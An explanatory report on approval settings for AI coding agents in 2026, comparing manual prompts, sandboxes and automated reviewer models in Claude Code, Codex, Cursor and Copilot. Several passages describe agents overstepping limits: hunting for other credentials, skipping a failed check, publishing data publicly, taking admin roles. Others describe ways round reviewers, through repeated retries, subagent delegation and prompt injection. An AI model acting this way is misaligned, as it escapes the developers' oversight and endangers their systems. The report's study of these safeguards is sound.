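# How developers supervise coding agents: approval settings, unattended runs and parallel agents

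## How coding agents ask for permission and what the settings change

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. They often run on a developer's own computer, where a command can delete files, use saved passwords or publish code. Each product therefore has settings that determine which actions need approval first and who or what gives it. At the start of 2026, Claude Code required the developer's approval for every file edit and shell command by default. By autumn, most sessions started with a second AI model approving actions instead.

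### Actions and code

A coding agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and everything it has gathered so far, then writes out one action, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running a command. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which might be the text of a file or an error message. The model then writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until it replies to the developer instead of acting. A permission prompt pauses the loop after the model has written an action and before the program carries it out, until the developer approves or rejects the action.

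Approving an agent's actions is a different job from reviewing its finished code. A developer who reads the code may well spot a wrong calculation, but won't learn from it that the agent deleted an unrelated folder along the way. Watching every command, however, tells the developer little about whether the calculation is right. Commands also take effect at once, while faulty code usually does no harm until someone runs it. The two jobs overlap in places. An edit is both an action and a piece of code, and approving a test command also approves running whatever the agent has just written into the tests.

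Most teams track their code with a program called git, and several of its terms appear in this report. A repository is a project's folder plus the history of its files. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history. A branch is a separate line of commits, so work on it doesn't change the main version. To push is to copy commits to a shared server such as GitHub. A pull request proposes merging a branch into the main version and lets colleagues review the changes first.

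### One task under four settings

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, install a package that the fix needs, and push the branch. The table follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and assumes the developer has no saved rules.

| Step | Manual approval | Automatic file edits | Automated reviewer | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the source code | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
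| Run the tests | Asks developer | Asks developer | Second model checks | Runs |
| Edit the source code | Asks developer | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Install the package | Asks developer | Asks developer | Second model checks | Runs |
| Run the tests again | Asks developer | Asks developer | Second model checks | Runs |
| Commit | Asks developer | Asks developer | Second model checks | Runs |
| Push the branch | Asks developer | Asks developer | Second model checks | Runs |

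With manual approval, one small repair brings up six prompts. Allowing file edits automatically removes only one of those prompts, but it would remove forty in a larger job with forty edits. This setting suits developers who would rather read all the changes together afterwards. It also lets the agent move, copy and delete files inside the project folder without asking. Some edits still bring up a prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added one for edits to files that can run code by themselves, such as the scripts a terminal loads when it opens.

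With the automated reviewer on, the developer sees no prompts in this task unless something goes wrong. The reviewer, a second model, checks five actions, most of which its default rules allow. The agent can install packages that the project already lists as dependencies, but the reviewer has to judge any new package. The rules also allow the agent to push to any ordinary branch of the repository, including the main one. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer.

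Bypass mode looks the same to the developer, since nothing interrupts the task, but no second model checks the agent's actions. For example, bypass mode would let the agent force the push and overwrite the shared history, which the reviewer blocks by default. A few actions still prompt for approval, including deleting the whole home folder. Anthropic tells developers to use the mode only inside a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage the computer itself.

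### The modes and their nearest equivalents

Claude Code has six permission modes. The equivalents below come from Cursor's *Run Modes*, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* (for Copilot in VS Code), and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions guide).

| Claude Code | What runs without asking | Codex | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
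| `default` (Manual) | Reading | Read-only sandbox | Allowlist, with nothing on the list | Manual permissions |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, editing and common file commands in the project | Ask for approval | Allowlist, with sandboxing on | Manual permissions, with a saved approval for the folder |
| `plan` | Reading, and commands the reviewer allows; no edits until the developer accepts a plan | Read-only sandbox | No such run mode | No such permission level |
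| `auto` | Whatever the automated reviewer allows | Approve for me (Auto-review) | Auto-review | Assisted permissions |
| `dontAsk` | Reading and pre-approved actions; Claude Code refuses the rest | Approvals set to `never`, inside a sandbox | No such run mode | No such permission level |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Full access | Run Everything | Allow all |

The matches are loose, mostly because of sandboxes. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a running command can reach. OpenAI treats the sandbox and the approval setting as separate controls, and switching from a human reviewer to an automated one doesn't change the sandbox. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder with the network off, and it asks for approval only to go beyond those limits.

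In Codex, the same repair needs no approval for the edit or the two test runs. The install and the push need approval because they use the network. The commit probably does too, because OpenAI makes git's own records read-only inside the sandbox and a commit has to write to them. That would make three prompts, compared with six in Claude Code's Manual mode, and a person answers them in both products. Cursor's sandbox is more permissive about installs, since its default network list includes the main public package registries.

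A sandbox can remove most approval prompts before a second model has to review any actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but with the automated reviewer, only 3 ended with the agent stopping to ask. They note that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's setup, so other companies' numbers may differ. The snapshot also doesn't show whether the reviewer's decisions were sound, and fewer interruptions are an improvement only if they were.

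The products also differ in what happens when the reviewer refuses an action. Copilot asks the developer immediately, whereas Claude Code and Codex first let the agent try another approach. In Cursor, the agent can try another approach or contest the refusal, and if it contests the refusal, Cursor prompts the developer.

### Allow-rules

An allow-rule is a saved setting that approves a kind of command in advance. In the example task, a rule for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, would remove two of the six prompts under manual approval. Developers can write these rules in a settings file, but many create them from the approval prompt. Copilot, for instance, lets the developer allow a command once, for the rest of the session or always. The approval can cover either the exact command or any command that starts the same way.

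Rules that match only the start of a command can approve far more than one command. In Claude Code, `Bash(npm test)` approves a single command, while `Bash(python:*)` approves any command that begins with `python`, which is close to approving everything because Python will run whatever program it receives. Such rules seem to be common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but it is unclear whether those percentages are of all users or only of users with a rule. The company published the figures while arguing for its automated reviewer, and they count rules, not the commands those rules let through. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar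 habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" allowed every command starting with `python`. One settings file there always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with all approvals off.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules, because they would let commands skip the reviewer, but keeps narrow rules in force. It restores the broad rules when the session leaves auto mode.

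Rules can also tighten a setting. In Claude Code, an ask-rule brings up a prompt even when the mode would not, so a developer in auto mode can still require approval for each push. A deny-rule blocks an action in every mode, including bypass. Telling the agent "don't push" in the conversation is weaker. The reviewer in auto mode applies that instruction by rereading the conversation each time, but in a long session Claude Code may have condensed the early messages and lost the instruction. Written rules are checked against the text of a command, so they can miss what the command does. Microsoft calls its terminal rules a convenience and "not a security boundary", partly because a disguised command can get past them.

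### How the defaults moved in 2026

Until spring 2026, Claude Code users who disliked the prompts had few options between writing allow-rules and switching the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the automated reviewer as a middle option, available at first as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported the launch on 25 March 2026 and noted that an administrator had to approve the feature before anyone could use it. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April. In May, Cursor stopped offering new users its Ask Every Time mode, and a week later it made its own Auto-review the recommended default.

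On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except where the user or an administrator had already set another default. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change on those plans the next week.

Enterprise customers moved to auto mode later than others. In August Anthropic hoped to switch the Enterprise plan within about a month, but in late September Enterprise sessions still started in Manual mode, and in its October announcement Anthropic promised to email administrators before any change. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code onward. Sessions still start in Manual mode at companies that keep their staff on an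 older version or use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Administrators can also set a different default or remove auto mode altogether. Runs launched by a script start in Manual mode too, and because nobody is there to approve actions, Claude Code refuses any that need approval unless the script has arranged for it in advance.

Not all the other makers have followed. Copilot still defaults to Manual permissions, and OpenAI recommends starting with Ask for approval for most tasks. But Codex users already avoid most of the prompts that Claude Code's Manual mode would show them, because Codex runs in a sandbox, so OpenAI disagrees less than it appears to.

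### Who approves, and how many agents run

All these settings determine whether the developer, a second model or nobody approves the agent's actions. A developer also has to decide how many agents to run at once. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) complains that most arguments about autonomy conflate how much a single agent may do alone with how well a person can coordinate many. The two are separate in practice, since a developer can run one agent in bypass mode or five agents that each wait for a person's approval.

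In some products, though, running agents in parallel can mean giving up permission prompts. Cursor's cloud agents, which suit parallel work because they run on separate machines, never ask for approval. In VS Code, a Copilot session that works in a worktree (an extra copy of the project folder, useful for keeping agents apart) always runs with Allow all, so a developer who opens one for a second agent gets no permission prompts from that agent.

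## The case for a person approving each action

Some developers would still choose manual approval over the newer defaults. An agent works from a few typed sentences, while the developer knows what those sentences meant, which parts of the system other people depend on, and which side effects would be unacceptable. Supporters of manual approval also argue that mistakes are easier to correct early, that the developer is responsible for the result whoever wrote it, and that approving changes one by one keeps the developer's understanding of the code up to date. These arguments are strong, but not all of them support requiring approval for every command.

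### Requests with more than one meaning

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user could have resolved this ambiguity by glancing at the delete command, but even a more skilled agent could not have resolved it by reading the repository.

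Misreadings like this are common. Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 real sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or objected to its work. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of these episodes, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left an important gap in the request. The developer had to object first in 91% of the cases with a fix in the logs, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. This split is partly a result of the study's method, which counted only breakdowns that a developer objected to, so the figures don't measure how often agents catch a misreading unprompted.

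A second model doesn't remove the difficulty, because it has to judge consent from the same few words. Anthropic's reviewer should block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. But when Anthropic examined dangerous actions the reviewer had allowed, it found that in most cases the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

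One advantage of a permission prompt is that it appears even when the agent hasn't noticed that a request is unclear. Agents don't reliably ask for clarification themselves. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected for *SWE-chat*, users interrupted the agent in roughly 3.5% to 5% of turns, more often than the agent stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all prompts. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a method for picking questions whose answers would change the code, reports that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions and can ask about things the developer has already explained. Auto mode makes questions rarer still because it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification (Anthropic, *permission modes*).

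### Commands, edits and plans

The mistakes a developer can catch at an approval prompt depend on what the prompt shows. Tang and colleagues mention an agent that took a request for pagination to mean infinite scroll, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through.

If the agent has to submit a plan first, the plan will probably mention loading more orders as the user scrolls. The developer can reject that line in a few seconds, before any code exists. If the developer approves individual edits instead, the mistake should show up in the first or second file, when the agent adds code that responds to scrolling. A developer who approves only commands may miss it, because the commands run tests that the agent wrote for infinite scroll, and those tests pass. Somebody then finds the mistake when they open the finished page, and several files have to be rewritten.

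For the branch deletion, the order is reversed. A plan to "remove stale branches" would have looked fine, and there were no edits to read. Only the command showed that the agent was about to delete branches on the server. Tang and colleagues found similar cases in which agents deployed the wrong page to a live site or committed work to the wrong branch. Requiring approval for commands is the way to stop actions that take effect outside the code.

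Approving each edit also lets developers catch an agent that ignores instructions. This was the most common breakdown in Tang's data, present in 38% of episodes. In one, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. A good plan doesn't prevent this, because the agent can depart from it. Developers who read each edit can also catch an agent that treats a question about the code as permission to change it.

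Claude Code lets developers combine these checks. They can rewrite a plan themselves before accepting it, then have the agent carry it out in auto mode or approve each edit by hand. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some of that gap must exist because most commands are harmless, and rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better one. Still, the figures suggest that developers scrutinize a plan more closely than another shell command in a long series.

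### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking a question interrupts the developer, but it can prevent a mistake that would take longer to fix. In the simplest version of this trade-off, let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *R* the time it would take to find and repair the mistake later, and *c* the time the question takes. Asking saves time on average when *p* × *R* is greater than *c*. If a question takes 30 seconds and the repair would take 20 minutes, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. *c* should include the time the developer needs to get back into other work, which can be much longer than the time spent answering.

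Long tasks are harder to reason about because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents, then built a model of this problem in *When Should Users Check?* The participants usually checked the result first. If it was wrong, they looked back through the steps to find the first error and told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid everything from that point.

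The model assigns a time to each of those stages. If every step succeeds with probability *q*, the first error falls on the *m*th step after the last check with probability *q*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *q*). For each possible position of the next check, the model multiplies these probabilities by the time needed to find and redo the work, then adds the time for the check. It works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. That schedule has fewer checks when the agent is reliable and more when redoing work is slow.

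Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, or 13.5% less time, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. Nearly all the benefit came from errors made early, where the checks cut task time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and made tasks slightly longer for late errors.

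This is decent evidence that correcting errors early helps, but it doesn't support approving every step. The study compared a few checks with one, and the participants weren't programming. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, which favours checking. The simulated agent got only 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, and with a more reliable agent the same model would schedule fewer interruptions.

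However, the model accounts only for time, and some mistakes can't be repaired. For those, *R* is so large that even a small chance of error justifies a question. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be. The question also has to be useful, but *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete programming requests, notes that researchers still know little about which missing details are most worth asking about, or whether users can supply them.

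### Responsibility and understanding

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of developers who closely control their agents. The title refers to vibe coding, in which a person accepts an agent's code without reading it. The researchers watched 13 professionals with at least three years' experience use agents, and collected 99 survey responses from 4,141 emails.

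Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change. Of the other four, one kept no agent-written code and three checked the work by trying out the program. The developers also kept the agent's tasks small, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two of them had drawn up plans of 70 steps or more with an agent's help, but neither let it carry out more than six steps at a time.

Survey respondents rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.1 out of 6. Thirty-three described agents as suitable for small or simple tasks, and one disagreed. For business logic and work that needs knowledge of the field, 15 called them unsuitable and two called them suitable. Nobody thought agents were ready to operate with complete autonomy. One respondent reviewed everything because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables".

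One argument for approving each action is that developers are responsible for what their agents do. If an agent's change takes down a payment system, colleagues will ask the developer to explain it, and they won't accept "the agent did it" as an answer. It seems unreasonable to hold developers answerable for actions they never had the chance to refuse. They can still refuse a code change when they review the finished work, but a deployment or a deletion takes effect at once. Responsibility is therefore a much better reason to require approval for commands with lasting effects than for each edit.

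One argument for reading edits as they arrive is that a developer who follows a change in small pieces learns how the code now works, and can repair it later without having to relearn it. Six of the developers Huang and colleagues observed stressed that people need to understand a codebase to review production code. In a survey for *Hedwig* by Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), 12 of the 21 experienced agent users worried about losing that understanding. Neither group measured whether approving edits preserves understanding, so this remains a plausible belief that many practitioners share.

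The findings from Huang and colleagues also need to be read with some care. About 2% of the emails produced an answer, so the respondents may not be typical. The study describes agents from 2025, and Huang and colleagues accept that better tools may since have reduced the need to read every line. More importantly for the choice of settings, the study describes people who control agents through small tasks, plans and code review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, likewise heard from 17 developers that oversight can begin before the agent does anything. A developer can work this way and still let routine commands run without an approval prompt.

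### Asking only at boundaries

The usual objection to manual approval is that nobody can read so many prompts properly, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Supporters can reply that agents should therefore ask less often and at better-chosen moments. An agent could run tests and edit ordinary files freely, but ask for approval before it touches production code, changes an interface that other programs rely on, or departs from the agreed plan. Developers seem to want something like this. In the survey for *Hedwig*, 11 of the 21 respondents preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

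Hedwig, published in May 2026, is a coding agent that tries to learn when those moments occur. The developer can set hard limits in plain language, such as never writing to the production settings folder, and the program enforces them whatever the model outputs. A small statistical model scores every other proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later inspection, and those below 0.20 stopped for approval. The scoring model updates after every decision, so the agent becomes more likely to ask about a file after several refusals and less likely after a run of approvals. The agent can also pause on its own when it faces a design choice.

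Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They trained it on invented decisions from a cautious developer and, separately, from a permissive one. They gave Claude Code the same preferences in written instructions, and another AI model judged which operations needed approval.

| Invented developer | Approvals needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with written instructions |
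|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times and caught all 4 | Asked twice and caught 2 |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Claude Code failed to ask before making two changes to how functions are called, although its instructions told it to. That supports the case for enforcing approval outside the agent. But the count excluded Claude Code's own permission prompts, which in Manual mode would have shown the developer every write. The test was also tiny, with one run per condition and no real developer. It is unclear how well the method would work with someone who approves prompts without reading them, since Hedwig would count those approvals as evidence of trust. Hedwig does record how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help.

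Developers can already build a cruder version in Claude Code by approving a plan, switching to auto mode and adding ask-rules for pushes and deployments. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that developers review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers had written in the spring that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

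## The case for a second model approving actions

The companies that build automated reviewers accept that a careful person can do better, but they doubt that many people stay careful. After dozens of harmless prompts, a developer may well be approving commands without reading them, while a model applies the same instructions to every command. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the automated reviewer's block rate stayed level.

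Their second argument is that developers who are annoyed by the prompts may turn them off. By Anthropic's count in August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% combines a drastic choice with a mild one, since "don't ask again" may save a rule for a single harmless command. The 25% is stronger evidence, though some of those sessions may have run in containers, where Anthropic itself recommends bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behavior at OpenAI, where frustrated users switch to Full Access. Osmani calls it "permission laundering" when approval fatigue leads people to give agents far more access than they need. A developer who would otherwise turn the checks off would still get some review from a second model, even an imperfect one.

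Trębacz and colleagues also argue for using a separate model to review actions instead of trusting the agent to stop itself. OpenAI optimizes the agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately.

Anthropic adds that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This is weak evidence for the mode, because the people who chose it may already have been heavier users.

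### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's threat model lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager: it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find. It may misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. Somebody may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

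Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because its internal testing had produced examples of both. In one example, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skips the check. Anthropic's August post describes a case where Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt. It also stopped Claude from choosing a role with full administrative control when the task called for read-only access to billing.

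None of these agents was hostile. Each action looked like ordinary problem-solving taken too far, so a search for malicious intent would probably have missed it. The cases show what sort of action the reviewer can stop, but Anthropic picked them, so they don't show how reliably it does so.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code sorts every action into one of three tiers, and most never reach the reviewer.

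The first tier covers the developer's own rules and a fixed list of safe tools. A matching rule usually determines immediately whether an action runs, and tools that only read or search run without review. The second tier covers edits inside the project folder, which also run without review because the developer can inspect and reverse them through git. Edits to git's own records, terminal startup scripts and Claude Code's configuration still go to the reviewer, even when those files are inside the project.

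Everything else falls into the third tier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The reviewer checks these in two stages:

1. A fast filter reads the conversation and the proposed action, then outputs a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, to allow or block. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, Claude Code runs it.
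2. If the filter flags the action, the same model gets the same input with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Its answer is the one that counts.

The second stage is needed because a filter that leans towards blocking stops too much harmless work. In Anthropic's March tests, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. The second stage needs little extra computation because it reuses the first stage's input, nearly all of which the model has already processed.

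The reviewer can be a different model from the one that does the coding. At launch, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by September 2026 Anthropic had made Sonnet 5 the default. Each check adds a short wait before the command runs.

A separate scan checks web pages, file contents and command output for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scan adds a warning to treat that text as suspect and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the text, so the scan alone doesn't stop an attack. An attacker would have to get past the scan or persuade the agent to ignore the warning, and then get the resulting action past a reviewer that never read the planted text.

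### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (except simple lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to approve an action it should block. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a server definitely belonged to the agent, and the reviewer might accept the claim. Removing tool results keeps hostile text in files and web pages from reaching the reviewer. Anthropic argues that the reviewer seldom needs these results. If a web page tells the agent to send saved passwords to a stranger's address, the reviewer can reject the action without seeing the page.

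When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read. When it saw only the actions, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer often can't determine where a detail came from. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The reviewer can't see the lookup, so it can't determine whether the agent found that name or made it up, or whose job it was. It should block the deletion, even if the agent picked the right job.

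Some later changes to Claude Code work around what the reviewer can't see. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and shows the reviewer the result. The reviewer also blocks forced deletion of a whole folder when the command specifies the folder only through a variable whose value came from earlier output. The agent can retry with the full path written out, which the reviewer can check.

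### The trust boundary and the rules

By default, the reviewer trusts the project folder and the remote copies of the repository that were configured in git when the session began. It treats everything else as external. A company with many repositories and storage servers will therefore get false alarms until someone describes those resources to the reviewer. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* advises writing the descriptions in plain prose, as if for a new engineer. An entry might mark every repository under the company's GitHub account as trusted, or explain that one storage area holds only build files.

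The reviewer then applies its rules in a set order:

- Hard blocks stop an action whatever the user asked for. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the trust boundary.
- Soft blocks cover destructive or risky acts such as force-pushing, deploying to production, or downloading a script and running it straight away.
- Exceptions lift a soft block for routine cases, such as installing packages that the project already lists.
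- A message from the user that directly describes the exact action also lifts a soft block.

Developers can add to all of these lists, but they can easily remove protection by accident. A custom list of soft blocks replaces all the built-in ones unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. The reviewer ignores rules in the project's own settings files so that a downloaded repository can't add its own exceptions.

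Anthropic has also changed the defaults considerably. The launch rules, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted on his weblog, blocked direct pushes to the main branch because such pushes bypass review by colleagues. The reviewer now allows them, but Anthropic has also added many blocks since launch, including one on disabling security tests.

### The branch deletion, step by step

For example, when a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent can list the branches on the server without review because listing them changes nothing. Deleting them with a command such as `git push origin --delete` followed by the branch names changes a shared server, so that command goes to the reviewer.

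The fast filter should flag the deletion. In the second stage, the reviewer finds a matching soft block, since the launch rules list deleting remote branches alongside force-pushing. No exception applies. The reviewer then checks the user's message, which doesn't name the branches or mention the server, so the block stands.

The reviewer decides without seeing the list of branches, because the list was the output of a command. Colleagues may have merged all of them months ago, and the user may have wanted them deleted. If so, the user only has to send one more message. The agent can show the list and ask, and a reply such as "delete these five branches on the server" specifies the exact action and lifts the block.

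A saved allow-rule could let a command bypass the reviewer. Auto mode suspends only rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A rule for `git push *` is narrower, so it probably stays in force, and it would match the deletion command, which begins with `git push`. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through without review. Developers can prevent this with the `classifyAllShell` setting, which suspends nearly all their allow-rules for shell commands, but each of those commands then has to wait for the reviewer.

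### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. At launch, the agent also received a written explanation. In most sessions it now receives only a fixed phrase in its place, "Blocked by classifier". The developer gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent refusals.

Mistaken blocks are tolerable because the agent can continue after one. If each ended the session, even a low false-block rate would ruin long tasks. But an agent that has gone wrong could also use its retries to find a harmful action that the second model allows, so auto mode has limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in a session. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. If Claude Code reaches a limit and prompts the developer, approving the action resumes auto mode.

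Runs launched by a script have no developer to prompt. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By September, it instead refused the action and let the agent continue. This change keeps a series of mistaken blocks from ending an overnight run, but it also means that the limit no longer stops a misbehaving agent.

Actions can also get past the reviewer when an agent passes part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. Suppose the main agent told a subagent to delete all the old branches on the server. That instruction would appear where the user's message normally does, so the deletion would look authorized. Claude Code therefore has the reviewer check the task before the subagent starts, when it can still be compared with what the user wrote. Anthropic described this check in March, but according to its documentation, versions before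 2.1.178 didn't have it.

The reviewer then checks each of the subagent's actions as usual. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its whole history, in case the subagent was hijacked midway by something it read. If the history looks suspicious, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent.

### How Codex's reviewer differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer with a smaller area to guard and more evidence to work from.

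| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| Evidence it reads | User's messages, agent's actions, standing project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant actions and their results |
| Further checks | Claude Code supplies the git status before some commands | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
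| Repeated blocks | Prompts the developer after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Overriding a block | The developer states the exact action or approves a retry | The developer approves one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

In the branch example, Codex would need network access to delete anything on the server, so with the network off, the request would go to Auto-review. The reviewer could read the list of branches and perhaps check whether colleagues had merged them. It might then approve a deletion that Claude Code's reviewer would have to block.

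The extra evidence also exposes the reviewer to hostile text and the agent's own arguments. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands without the user's approval. Anthropic's experiments support showing the reviewer less, but they tested the company's own model and instructions, and OpenAI's reviewer may handle the longer transcript better.

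Auto-review doesn't check actions the sandbox already permits. An agent can therefore delete a source file inside the project folder without review, whereas Claude Code's reviewer would check the deletion command. However, the sandbox limits what a command can reach even if no model flags it. If the reviewer handles too many routine requests, OpenAI advises teams to adjust the sandbox, for instance by making one more folder writable, before they loosen the reviewer's policy.

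### Whether a model can infer consent

Both reviewers have to work out what the user agreed to. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, says Auto-review can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it. But users rarely list what is off-limits, and a single sentence can greatly affect what an agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents overstep on harmless tasks, compared pairs of scenarios with and without a declaration of consent. Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time without the declaration and never with it. Those figures describe the agent, not the reviewer, but the reviewer has to work from the same messages.

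Anthropic's reviewer model is meant to limit guessing by treating anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act, and approval of one action doesn't extend to similar ones later. Checking whether the user named an action is easier than deciding what the user would have wanted.

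This seems a sensible way to divide the errors, because a mistaken block usually leads to a retry or a short message, while a mistaken approval can destroy somebody's work. The reviewer still wrongly approved some actions, mostly because it read too much into what the user had said. Blocks also interrupt work. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

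The rule also fails when users name a command without knowing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tool replaced the project's source code with a comment. In a second case, a database update the user requested also deleted three tables. A person shown a permission prompt would have seen the same harmless-looking command and probably approved it too.

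*Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. With that report, the reviewer blocked both commands, and the agent then finished each task safely. Decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. Commands that affect someone else's server, as the branch deletion would, are presumably harder to test in a sandbox.

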